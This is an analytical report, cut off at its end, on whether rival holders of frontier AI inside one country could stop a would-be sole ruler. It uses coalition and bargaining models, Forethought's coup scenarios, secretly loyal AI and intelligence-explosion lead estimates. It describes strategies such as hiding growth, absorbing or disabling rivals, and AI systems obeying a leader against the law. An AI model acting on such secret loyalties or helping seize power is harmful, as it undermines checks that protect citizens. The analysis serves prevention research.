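# Rival holders of frontier AI inside one country as a check on a would-be sole ruler

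## The question and the background it needs

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The AI company Anthropic calls this need for cooperation a "natural check" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its account of how its AI model Claude should behave. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have also needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, who could challenge them, and that company heads have similarly needed boards and senior executives.

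AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would take away much of their leverage over a would-be sole ruler. One check that might remain is rivalry between several organisations in the same country, each with capable AI of its own. If one of them, or the head of state, tried to take sole power, the others might be strong enough to prevent it. But whoever moved first might instead outgrow the others, take command of them, or shut down their systems before they had agreed on what was happening.

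### What AI would change

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. Davidson also discusses it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, where he recalls a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. Although they had the guns, dissatisfaction was widespread, and the country could not function well unless other people cooperated. Davidson argues that a junta with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people.

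The armed forces are the clearest case. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same, so a president would find it hard to get their help with an illegal seizure of power. A robot that fully replaces a soldier would refuse to help only if someone designed it to, and Davidson thinks current law might allow its makers to have it simply obey the commander-in-chief. Officials can also be a check, because they use discretion in carrying out orders and sometimes blow the whistle. Even strikes lose their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

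Forethought sorts the danger into three risk factors:

- A leader could have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to him or her alone. One of the report's examples is an army that buys robots in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- AI systems could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent owner.
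- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that beats top human experts at the things a coup needs, such as weapons development, cyber offence and political strategy. This danger does not depend on robots in the barracks, because a small group could use such AI to plan a coup of the ordinary kind or to build up a force in secret.

All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025.

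One response is to build refusal into the AI. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. That would restore some of the old check for as long as the people in charge of the system leave the refusal in place. Forethought warns that any further training could produce a model that acts against its original rules. Refusing is also weaker than obstructing, and the absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's document restrict Claude's own actions without requiring it to stop anyone else. A would-be sole ruler, meaning a person trying to gain unchecked power over a country, may find more compliant AI elsewhere. Stopping that person would then take a counterweight, a force or institution outside their command and strong enough to obstruct them.

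### A conditional claim about rivals

Forethought holds that rivals could be that counterweight, though only under some conditions. If everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". But access to the best AI may become so concentrated that a few people have much stronger capabilities than everybody else.

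Most of the argument is about why access to the most capable AI could become concentrated. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expects the field to narrow further. Training costs are rising (it cites an estimate of over a billion dollars for the largest single training run by the start of 2027), a government might merge the leading projects, and the first project to automate AI research might gain a growing lead over the rest. Access could also narrow within each project. Executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted use of the newest system while employees and the public get a weaker or later version, and once AI does the research, no human researcher needs the newest system.

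None of this is certain, and Hadshar, also the sole author of *Extreme power concentration*, lists some forces that push the other way. Progress may come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing a model does while answering, which more firms could afford. The feedback loop of AI improving AI may also stall, letting firms that are behind catch up.

The claim that equals would check one another gets much less defence, though it needs more. The best argument for it is self-interest. Hadshar observes that most powerful people today stand to lose out to a rival if power becomes extremely concentrated, and she expects them to fight "tooth and nail" to keep what they have. Forethought adds that nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to want protection against a seizure. These are good reasons to want a check, but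 they do not show that rivals would manage to act together when someone tried to take power. A general who dreads living under a company chief's rule may be willing to rule alone, or to join whoever looks likely to win.

Nobody expects the case in the conditional, where every citizen has the best military AI, and Forethought itself advises against sharing military capabilities widely. A country might instead have a handful of organisations with capable AI, unequal in strength and partly dependent on one another. We therefore need to find out whether a handful of near-equals would restrain each other, and whether they would stay near-equal for long enough to matter.

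### Who the rivals are

In this report, a holder is an organisation that can run capable AI on its own decision, whether or not it built the system. Four kinds of holder matter inside one country.

AI companies are the obvious rival holders because they train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Security agencies (intelligence services and national police) have skill in surveillance and hacking, and legal authority to use it. Armed forces have weapons. Regional governments, such as American states or German Länder, have their own budgets and police, and elected ones can claim to speak for their citizens in a way no company can. But they are the least certain candidates because they would mostly have to buy or rent their AI.

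The would-be sole ruler may come from any of these or may be the head of state. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely. The same organisation can therefore be a check in one scenario and the threat in another. Would-be rulers also start from quite different positions. A president often already has formal command of the armed forces and the national security agencies, so two of the four kinds of rival start as the president's subordinates, while the head of an AI company starts with control of one company.

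### Access and control

A holder of frontier AI has control of it, which is the power to run, change or withhold an AI system without anyone's consent. Access is only permission to use the system, so it does not make someone a holder. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) can run the model.

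Two arrangements between OpenAI and the US government show the difference between having access to AI models and controlling them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only deployment", in which the department uses the models through the cloud while OpenAI runs the safety systems around them and updates the classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. The department has access, but OpenAI keeps at least technical control because it could change those systems or cut off the service, whether or not the law or the contract allowed it.

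Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has something closer to control. In August 2025 the laboratory announced that its supercomputer, Venado, was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists from two other national laboratories were to share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The chips and the copy of the model are both on a government site, so OpenAI presumably could not withdraw the model without the government's cooperation.

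Anthropic describes Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Department of War and other national security agencies, for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In April 2026 the company told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks, Newsday (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it also said that it cannot see what happens there and has no "kill switch". Anthropic was contesting a supply-chain-risk designation, a government finding that bars a supplier's products from defence work, so it had a strong incentive to stress how little it could do. If its description is accurate, the armed forces are closer to being a holder of frontier AI than the word "customer" suggests.

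An agency with its own copy of a model on a sealed network is closer to independence, but perhaps not fully independent. The model's maker would find it hard to switch the copy off, but an agency that cannot improve or replace the model will fall behind unless the maker keeps supplying new versions. A company that keeps its weights on rented machines can also lose the use of them if the machines' owner cuts off access or is pressured to do so. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Counting the organisations that use capable AI will therefore overstate the number that could act independently in a crisis.

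### What a rival would have to do

Suppose several real holders exist and one of them, the first mover, acts to take sole power. To stop it, another holder must notice what is happening, judge it illegitimate, act with others in time, and survive retaliation.

A military build-up used to be fairly easy to notice, because armies are large and raising one takes many people and a long time. Forethought argues that AI could design and manufacture weapons without human workers who might reveal the work. It also notes that, as of early 2025, developers had no duty to disclose what the models they used internally could do. A rival might therefore watch the first mover's public products and miss what its internal models can do.

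A rival holder must then judge whether a bid for power is legitimate. Anthropic offers three tests that a human observer could use as well as an AI: whether someone is gaining power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether that power remains subject to courts, elections and other checks, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. An open military coup fails all three, but many seizures of power are less obvious. On AXRP, Davidson describes the "executive coup", in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another. Venezuela is his best example, and he finds it hard to say when the old order ended there. A holder that waits for an unmistakable breach may therefore act too late, but one that uses powerful AI on an early suspicion, without a mandate, may look like the usurper itself.

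Acting together is harder still. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, which treats a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fire on one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side, and the plotters try to convince everyone that the others have already joined them. They often gather the senior officers and announce that all of them have agreed to the coup, expecting that nobody will object. Davidson says a tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers do not know that they are the majority. He thinks it would also be enough for a tenth of a country's military AI to obey the plotter if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

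Rivals may not be a reliable check on a would-be sole ruler. Three AI companies and an intelligence agency, for example, might all oppose someone who tries to take sole power and still do nothing because each is waiting for a sign from the others. They may also have only days to respond to AI-driven events, compared with months in earlier crises. AI's speed could also help them if their own AI detects the danger sooner and they have already set up ways to communicate.

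Retaliation is the last hurdle, and it makes the others harder to overcome, because a holder that expects to lose its data centres as soon as it objects has a strong reason to stay quiet. The first mover may have the support of the law, or at least of the police.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding the whole sequence is. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step once it has completed the previous ones, its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With three such rivals, each able to stop the first mover alone, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 79 per cent, but only if their failures are independent. They probably would not be, because rivals that rely on the same supplier, or are all waiting for each other, tend to fail together. Extra holders help to the extent that they fail for different reasons, so a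 third rival that tends to fail with the first adds very little.

### Restraint, absorption and neutralisation

If rivals can do all this and everyone knows it, nobody tries to seize sole power, because everyone expects an attempt to fail. If the rivals cannot, whoever moves first has two ways to deal with them.

Absorption brings a rival under the first mover's command through law, money, appointment or threat, and leaves its capabilities intact. Neutralisation makes a rival unable to act by disabling its systems, cutting its supplies or removing its leaders. Forethought describes a hypothetical scenario that combines both, in which a president uses superior cyber capabilities to hack the army's AI systems, disables some of them, and uses the rest to impose martial law.

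The difference matters because absorbing a rival strengthens the first mover as well as removing an opponent. Suppose there are five holders of equal strength and, for simplicity, that strength adds up. The first mover starts at one against four. Absorbing one rival makes it two against three, and absorbing a second puts it ahead, three against two. If it could only neutralise rivals, it would have to knock out three just to equal the one remaining. A first mover that can choose should therefore prefer to absorb, and each rival it absorbs makes the next one easier to frighten.

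Absorbing rivals can also look like ordinary policy. In Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, the US government fears that China will overtake it and consolidates all American AI development under one classified council of officials and company executives. The consolidation is peaceful, and there is a respectable argument for it. By the time the executives could seize outright control of the council, there are no outside companies left to object.

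## Whether weaker holders would combine against the strongest

Several weaker holders may together be stronger than the first mover, but they would not necessarily join forces. Most of the theory on this comes from studies of warlords, generals and party bosses. How far it applies to AI companies and government agencies depends especially on whether rivals can see one another's strength, divide it and take it.

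### When nobody can win

Mancur Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that autocracy is very profitable because a secure ruler can tax a whole country, so people who overthrow a dictator usually appoint themselves the next one. He explained the exceptions without assuming that some leaders are nobler than others. Democracy is most likely to emerge, he argued, when the people who removed the old ruler cannot set up a new autocracy, however much they would gain from it, because force and resources are so dispersed that no leader or group can overpower all the others.

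That kind of stalemate is not enough, because each leader might still become the autocrat of a small territory. Olson therefore adds that small autocracies must be unworkable, which happens if the rival groups live mixed together over one territory or if each leader believes that a small state would not survive, for instance because other autocrats would attack it. The leaders can then either keep fighting without result or agree to a truce. After a truce, they have selfish reasons to want independent courts, since they all gain when contracts are enforced. They can also accept elections, because nobody knows in advance who will win and any group can ally with others to stop one group from winning every time.

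Olson's main example is England in 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, and after Cromwell nobody could defeat all the rest. None of the victors of the Glorious Revolution was strong enough to rule alone, and none wanted to give William and Mary that power. The victors settled on a parliament that included them all, with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights to protect themselves from one another. Olson reads the founding of the United States similarly, as an agreement among 13 colonies that differed over religion and slavery and could not control each other.

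The evidence is thin, as Olson more or less concedes. There have been few spontaneous transitions of this kind, and most democracies in the English-speaking world owe too much to Britain to count as separate tests. Olson also thinks the restored Stuart kings might have defeated everyone if their mistakes had not united almost all the quarrelling factions against them. The English balance of power therefore depended partly on the kings' mistakes.

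A later formal model makes the truce look less fragile. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) shows that elections can be the best way for members of a ruling elite to share power. They may therefore hold elections and respect the results even if none of them can make a binding promise and the public poses no threat of rebellion.

AI holders fit Olson's conditions fairly well in one respect. Companies, agencies and the army mostly operate on the same territory and depend on the same few chip suppliers, so none of them could easily break away and form its own state, though a regional government might try. But rivals could also divide a country by function, which Olson did not consider. The generals could control the weapons, the intelligence chiefs the surveillance and a company the economy, with each answering to nobody in that domain. Such a deal would prevent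 any one of them from ruling alone, but it would not give citizens back their vote.

Olson attributes the balance to "accidents of history". He does not explain why it should last, or why two weaker leaders would refuse to help the strongest one crush a third.

### A model of who expels whom

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Their model has a fixed set of people, each with a known amount of power. A strong enough group can expel everyone else, and those expelled lose everything and cannot return. The people who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so partners may later expel one another, and everyone anticipates this.

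Suppose a small group Y sits inside a larger group X. Y wins within X if

power(Y) > α × power(X),

where α is at least one half. With α equal to one half, this is majority rule weighted by power.

Winning is not sufficient, because a group that wins may then turn on itself. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for groups that are self-enforcing, which they define by working upwards from the smallest:

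- A single person is always self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to expel.
- A larger group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that both wins within it and is itself self-enforcing.

Of the self-enforcing groups that win within the whole society, the one with the least total power ends up ruling, because each member's share is larger when the total is smaller. If no such group exists, everybody stays. The three economists also prove that the result is the same when the process is modeled as a game in which members propose smaller groups and vote on them.

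In an example with four holders under majority rule, a small AI company has strength 3, an intelligence agency 4, an army 5 and a leading AI company 10. The total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The leading company cannot win alone, but it could win with any one of the others. Whether it took one partner or two, it could expel them afterwards because it would have more than half the group's strength. Even the agency and the army have only 9 between them, against its 10.

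The small company, the agency and the army have 12 between them, which is enough to expel the leading company. They are also safe with each other. None has more than half of the 12. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with someone stronger. Neither the small company nor the agency wants that, so all three stay together.

In this case, weaker holders do combine against the strongest, but they do so to gain a larger share, whether or not the leading company has done anything wrong. This result is sensitive to small changes, as the table shows. Each row starts again from the original four holders and changes one thing.

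| Change | Strengths | Needed to win | Who rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | Small company, agency and army |
| The leading company grows to 13 | 3, 4, 5, 13 | More than 12.5 | Leading company alone |
| The leading company absorbs the small one | 4, 5, 13 | More than 11 | Leading company alone |
| The leading company disables the small one | 4, 5, 10 | More than 9.5 | Leading company alone |
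| The army grows to 8 | 3, 4, 8, 10 | More than 12.5 | Small company, army and leading company |
| Winning takes 60 per cent | 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 13.2 | Small company, agency and leading company |

If the leading company's strength is between 5 and 12, the other three expel it. Once its strength passes 12, it rules alone. Its position is therefore worst just before it becomes unbeatable, which gives it a strong incentive to hide its growth or to cross that range in a single jump.

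The leading company gains a majority whether it absorbs the small company or disables it, but absorption gives it a much larger margin. If it absorbs the small company, it has 13 against 9, and the agency and the army would have to grow by 44 per cent to catch up. If it disables the small company, it has 10 against 9, and they would have to grow by only 11 per cent. Neither move is possible within the model, because a holder with 10 out of 22 cannot expel anyone on its own and nobody's power ever changes. However, a purchase or a cyberattack creates a new distribution of power, and the same definitions can then be applied to it.

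The case of the stronger army is the most discouraging. The small company, the agency and the army would together have 15 against the leading company's 10. But the army's 8 is more than the other two have together, so if the three won, the army would dominate the others. The small company and the agency therefore refuse to combine with it against the leader, and the small company joins the army and the leading company in expelling the agency. The combined strength of the leader's rivals is thus a poor guide to whether they will act, because that also depends on how strong the second strongest holder is.

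Raising the winning share to 60 per cent represents a case where holders are hard to dislodge, for example because their data centres and networks are well defended. The three weaker holders can then no longer expel the leading company, but it cannot rule alone either, even if it grows to 13 (52 per cent of the total), absorbs the small company (59 per cent) or disables it (53 per cent).

Acemoglu and colleagues show that when power is nearly equal and a majority wins, only groups of certain sizes can last: one, three, seven, fifteen and so on. Adding more holders therefore does not always produce a larger ruling group. Five near-equal holders would not last as a group, because the three weakest could expel the other two and form a stable group of their own. The coalition that stops a would-be sole ruler may itself end up as three holders ruling jointly.

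### Uncertainty, cost and delay

Unlike everyone in the model, AI holders do not know how strong the others are. A rival can perhaps count a company's data centres from the air, but it may know little about its unreleased models. Suppose the three weaker holders know only that the leading company's strength is between 7 and 13, with every value equally likely. There is then a one in six chance that its strength exceeds 12, which would be enough to defeat them.

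That may not deter them. Expelling the leading company would raise each partner's share by 83 per cent (a factor of 22/12), or by an expected 53 per cent after allowing for the risk of defeat. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that fighting does almost no harm, and a real conflict could wreck data centres, power stations and the economy around them. If it destroyed more than about 35 per cent of what there is to share, all three would do better to keep the present division. A holder that expects to lose everything under the leader would accept far heavier losses, so the decision depends heavily on what each believes the leader intends.

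Coalitions also take time to form. If the leading company's strength grew by 5 per cent a month while the others' stayed the same, it would pass 12 in the fourth month. The others might spend those months arguing about who should act first, what evidence they need and who will run the country afterwards. It therefore matters a great deal how large the gaps between real AI developers are and how long they last.

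Even holders that agree about the danger may each hope that somebody else will deal with it. Olson argued that small groups can usually cooperate where large ones cannot, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and notices whether the others do their part. A handful of holders is a small group in his sense. But where any one of them could stop the first mover alone, extra holders can make inaction more likely. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n rivals gains b if somebody acts, and whoever acts pays a cost c. If the rivals all choose in the same way, each is willing to leave it to chance only when the probability that none of the others acts is c/b. The probability that nobody at all acts is then

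(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the burden of acting is half the benefit, this probability is 25 per cent with two rivals, 35 per cent with three and 42 per cent with five. The four holders in the worked example avoid this problem because the coalition needs every member. Without the small company, the agency and the army have a combined strength of only 9 against 10. No member can leave the work to the others, but this also means that a single refusal would defeat the coalition.

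*Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* (2022), a statistical study of elites in dictatorships, treats their ability to work together as separate from their power. On that view, even weak elites may restrain a powerful autocrat if they are united, while strong ones may fail because they are divided. Rival AI companies could find it hard to work together because they compete for the same customers and staff and have good commercial reasons to keep secrets from one another, including information that would show how strong they are.

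### Adding up strength and sharing out the winnings

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, so that 3, 4 and 5 make 12. The total may be lower, because three middling AI systems might be unable to find the flaws in a network that one excellent system can find, and organisations that have never worked together waste effort. If joining forces reduced the three partners' combined strength by more than a sixth, it would fall below 10 and they would lose. But combining different kinds of strength can also produce more than the sum. An army has weapons and barracks, an agency has informants and legal powers, and a company has engineers who understand the models. A coalition across these types might be much stronger than three companies with the same total compute.

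A more serious problem is that strength can change hands. In the model, an expelled member's power disappears. If three holders defeated a leading AI company in real life, its data centres and model weights would still exist, and soldiers would probably reach them first. The army has a strength of 5 and needs more than 7 to dominate the agency and the small company, so capturing just over a fifth of the leading company's strength would be enough if the other two got nothing. The other two can foresee this before they join, so a coalition that would hold together if the loser's power vanished may never form if one partner can take that power.

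The partners can share weights more easily than chips, because each can have a copy without taking anything from the others. If sharing the spoils adds the same amount k to each partner's strength, the army has 5 + k against 7 + 2k for the other two combined, so it can never overtake them. Chips given to one partner are unavailable to the others, and a data centre is hard to divide between three organisations that do not trust each other. A copy of the weights is also of limited use to a holder with nowhere to run it. The partners would therefore need an agreement about compute before they acted, and each would have to believe that the others would keep it once the danger had passed.

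Access is a much weaker kind of transfer. Under OpenAI's contract with the Department of War, for instance, it is unclear whether the models' strength should count toward OpenAI's total or the department's, and the answer might change during a crisis.

### Promises from a holder that is still growing

A leading company that expects to outgrow its rivals could promise to leave them alone later if they leave it alone now. Everyone might prefer that bargain to a fight. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such bargains can fail even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. The growing side cannot commit itself to restraint, because it will have no reason to keep its word once it has grown. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war have this structure, and that large, rapid shifts in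 power create the commitment problem. Both wrote mainly about states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Rival holders would be in the same position if the courts could no longer make the strongest of them obey.

In an example with invented numbers, control of a country is worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. Two holders can divide it peacefully or fight, and the winner of a fight keeps everything from then on. Each side loses 10 by fighting, even if it wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, but next year the faster-growing holder would win nine times out of ten.

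If the slower holder fights today, it can expect half of 1,000, less 10, which is 490. If it waits, it can receive at most 100 this year. Next year it could expect only a tenth of 900, less 10, from a fight, so its rival would have no reason to leave it more than 80. Waiting is therefore worth at most 180, and the slower holder attacks. Both would have been better off with an even split, worth 500 to each. The faster holder would promise that today, but next year it could expect 800 from fighting and only 450 from keeping its word, so the slower holder can't rely on the promise.

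The bargain is impossible because the balance of power shifts so quickly. If the faster holder's chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent, the slower one's threat to fight next year would still be worth 395. A payment of up to 100 this year could bring its total to 495, just enough to make waiting better than fighting now. The two could then reach a new settlement each year. Powell's point about rapid shifts is worrying for AI, since a company that automates its own research might change the balance faster than anyone could compensate the losers.

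The faster holder would normally prefer to wait, because delay favours it. But once it realises that its rivals have reason to attack, it has reason to hide its progress, or to attack first if surprise is an advantage. Signs that the others are forming an alliance could prompt such an attack, and research on dictatorships gives this worry some support. Using a formal model, *Frenemies* (Cuttner, 2021) found that coalitions among a dictator's elites can lead to more attempted purges instead of deterring them. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga, 2013) describes eliminating strong rivals as risky in the short term, because it may provoke an immediate coup, but useful in the long term, because those who remain are less able to punish the ruler. In Koga's model, a dictator is more likely to take the risk when the rivals' ability to mount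 a coup is temporarily low. An AI holder could have a similar opportunity while a competitor is moving its systems to a new data centre or has just lost access to a supplier.

Some rulers can make credible promises. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a ruling party can make a dictator's promise believable if the party effectively controls who gets political office and its members expect the party to last. This also benefits the dictator, because allies who trust the deal have less reason to conspire. The promise is credible because the ruler has given up something real. AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the party, but a leading company could give its rivals a copy of its model's weights, which it could not take back. That is more convincing than a promise to share profits in ten years, but the copy loses value as the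 company improves its own version.

The owners of the small company can avoid the problem by selling. They might not trust the leading company's promise to treat them as partners, but they can trust money already in their bank account. The leading company may therefore be able to buy the small company where an offer of alliance would fail, which would leave the agency and the army facing a holder with 13.

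### Giving way a little at a time

In these examples everyone can see that the leader is about to become much stronger. A real ruler's allies are often less certain, and they may let several small changes pass before they realise how much stronger the ruler has become.

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who governs with a coalition of allies. He can use his position to gain power at their expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup, but they see his actions only imperfectly. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while the allies can still remove him. If he keeps gaining power and survives, he eventually becomes an established dictator, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

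Carles Boix and Svolik developed the argument in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013). Parties, legislatures and councils can help a dictator's allies monitor him, which prevents some needless rebellions and makes real violations of their agreement to share power easier to spot. But these institutions work only while the allies could still rebel. Once the dictator is too strong for that, a council may still meet and discover violations, but it cannot punish them.

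Sensible allies would not necessarily rebel before this happened. Suppose each of them values the present arrangement at 100 and life under a sole ruler at 0, and rebelling loses them 20 whether or not it succeeds. Let s be the chance that a rebellion would succeed and b the chance that the ruler is trying to gain sole power. Rebelling is worth 100s − 20. Waiting is worth at least 100(1 − b), because the present arrangement continues if the ruler is harmless. An ally should therefore rebel only if s + b is greater than 1.2.

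If the ruler gains power slowly, it may never be rational for the allies to rebel. Suppose a rebellion at first has an 80 per cent chance of success, but the allies put the chance of a power grab at only 25 per cent. The sum is 1.05, so they wait. Later both figures are 55 per cent, and they still wait. By the time they are 95 per cent sure of his intentions, a rebellion has only a 20 per cent chance of success. If better monitoring had raised their suspicion to 50 per cent at the start, the sum would have been 1.3, and rebelling might have been worth the risk.

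Coalitions sometimes turn on their leaders. In a review of formal models of dictatorship, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that about a third involved overt violence. These figures cover only the leaders who fell, so they don't show how many others became too powerful to remove because nobody moved against them.

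AI could make gradual accumulation of power harder to resist. A dictator in Svolik's model takes power from his allies, who have a chance to notice the loss. An AI company can get stronger by training a better model or building another data centre. These steps take nothing from anyone and have ordinary commercial explanations. They may also be much larger than a dictator's. If one training run took the leading company from 10 to 13, its rivals would have no intermediate stage at which to organise resistance.

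The situation also differs if the strongest holder is already a head of state. Rulers normally have to share power to keep the support they need, as Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) note in a review of research on authoritarian regimes. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, discuss why dictators appoint loyalists to jobs that require competence, which protects the ruler from ambitious subordinates but makes the government worse at its work. A ruler with AI that was both loyal and competent would not have to choose between the two, and could dismiss capable allies who were still strong enough to object, before they had agreed to do so.

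## How large a lead would let the first mover ignore the rest

In the four-holder example, the leading company needed only slightly more than a fifth more strength to go from being the coalition's target to ruling alone. People usually describe AI leads in months, so we need to know how much extra strength a lead of a few months gives.

### Turning months into multiples

Suppose two holders each double some measure of research output every T months, and one is L months behind the other. The leader's output is then larger by a factor of

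2^(L/T).

The same lead in time gives the first mover a larger advantage when output grows faster. With a three-month lead, its output is about 1.2 times its rival's if both double their output every year, 2 times if they double it every three months, and 8 times if they double it every month.

If the first mover stays a fixed time ahead of a rival, the ratio of their capabilities is constant as long as the doubling time T is constant. The ratio grows only if T shrinks.

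The formula assumes that the follower has as much compute as the leader and makes the same progress L months later. It also assumes that neither copies nor obstructs the other, and that output doubles at a steady rate during the lag.

The size of a lead also depends on how we measure it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate that better software alone halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability roughly every 4.5 months. They also report that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. A three-month lead is therefore worth a factor of about 1.6 in training efficiency and about 2 in task length. Neither factor measures power, since an AI that can do a two-week programming task is not twice as good at taking over a ministry as one that can do a one-week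 task.

### What happens if progress speeds up

The doubling time could shrink if AI did more of the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The group focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

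Better AI enlarges the workforce that does AI research, but further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, called r, are above 1, because the larger workforce then more than makes up for the added difficulty, and it slows if r is below 1.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use averages from those areas to calculate that, once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

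Using the same numbers, if a follower starts down this path three months after the leader, the leader's software is already about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. A year after the leader started, it is 2.5 times as good, and after 17 months about ten times. The follower still reaches each level exactly three months after the leader, but by then the leader's software doubles more than three times in three months.

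These figures are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three research areas include values of r below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data also come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on extra chips.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of this kind mostly describe a growing supply of AI labour. They may understate the possible gains, because AI could also make its successors more intelligent. But he also notes that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date, as some models imply, only if the generation time (the time one AI system takes to produce the next and put it to work) falls rapidly towards zero. Ord thinks any period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation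 time.

The shorter the generation time, the more generations a rival is behind for the same lag in months. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation takes three months, a rival three months behind is one generation behind. If developers find a way to improve the same model every two weeks, that rival is about six generations behind. The rival can still survive that gap if each generation is only slightly better than the last.

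### Why a few months might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one project could dominate the rest even if AI improved without a sudden jump. A head start is worth more when technology is changing quickly.

Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to political checks, which they think work only "while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations.

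In cyber operations, a small lead may give a disproportionately large advantage. If the leader's AI finds a flaw in a rival's network that the rival's own AI misses, the leader may be able to shut down the whole network, even if its AI is only slightly better on average. If the attack stops the rival's research for two months, a three-month lead grows to five.

The leader could also turn its AI into ordinary military strength. Forethought argues that a single project might put more intellectual work into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. In one of its scenarios, a company automates its research, replaces its staff, and uses its enormous revenue to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

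Another danger is that everyone else comes to depend on the leader for protection. If AI can find flaws in software faster than people can repair them, companies and government agencies will need AI to defend their networks. They will naturally want the best AI, and if one company's is far ahead, no other may be good enough to protect them from that company. Forethought adds that the leader might become the main supplier of AI for developing military systems, and the only organisation with enough expertise to check its own products for secret loyalties.

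A leader could also try to preserve its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects. Forethought thinks a government that merged the main AI projects might give the combined project a lead of many years. Even rules meant to slow AI down could protect a leader. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

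Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that economies of scale widen a lead. If an organisation with twice the resources makes more than twice as much progress, it will keep pulling away. Suppose one company is twice as large as another and grows by 40 per cent a year, while the smaller one grows by 30 per cent. After ten years the larger company will be more than four times the size of the smaller one, whose lag will have grown from about 2.6 years to 5.5. This is worse for the follower than the earlier calculations, in which the lag stayed at three months.

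AI companies have some economies of scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. They think this is obviously happening already. But a big company can become slow and prone to infighting, and its discoveries often help competitors. Economies of scale lead to dominance only if they outweigh these disadvantages.

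### What could keep the others close

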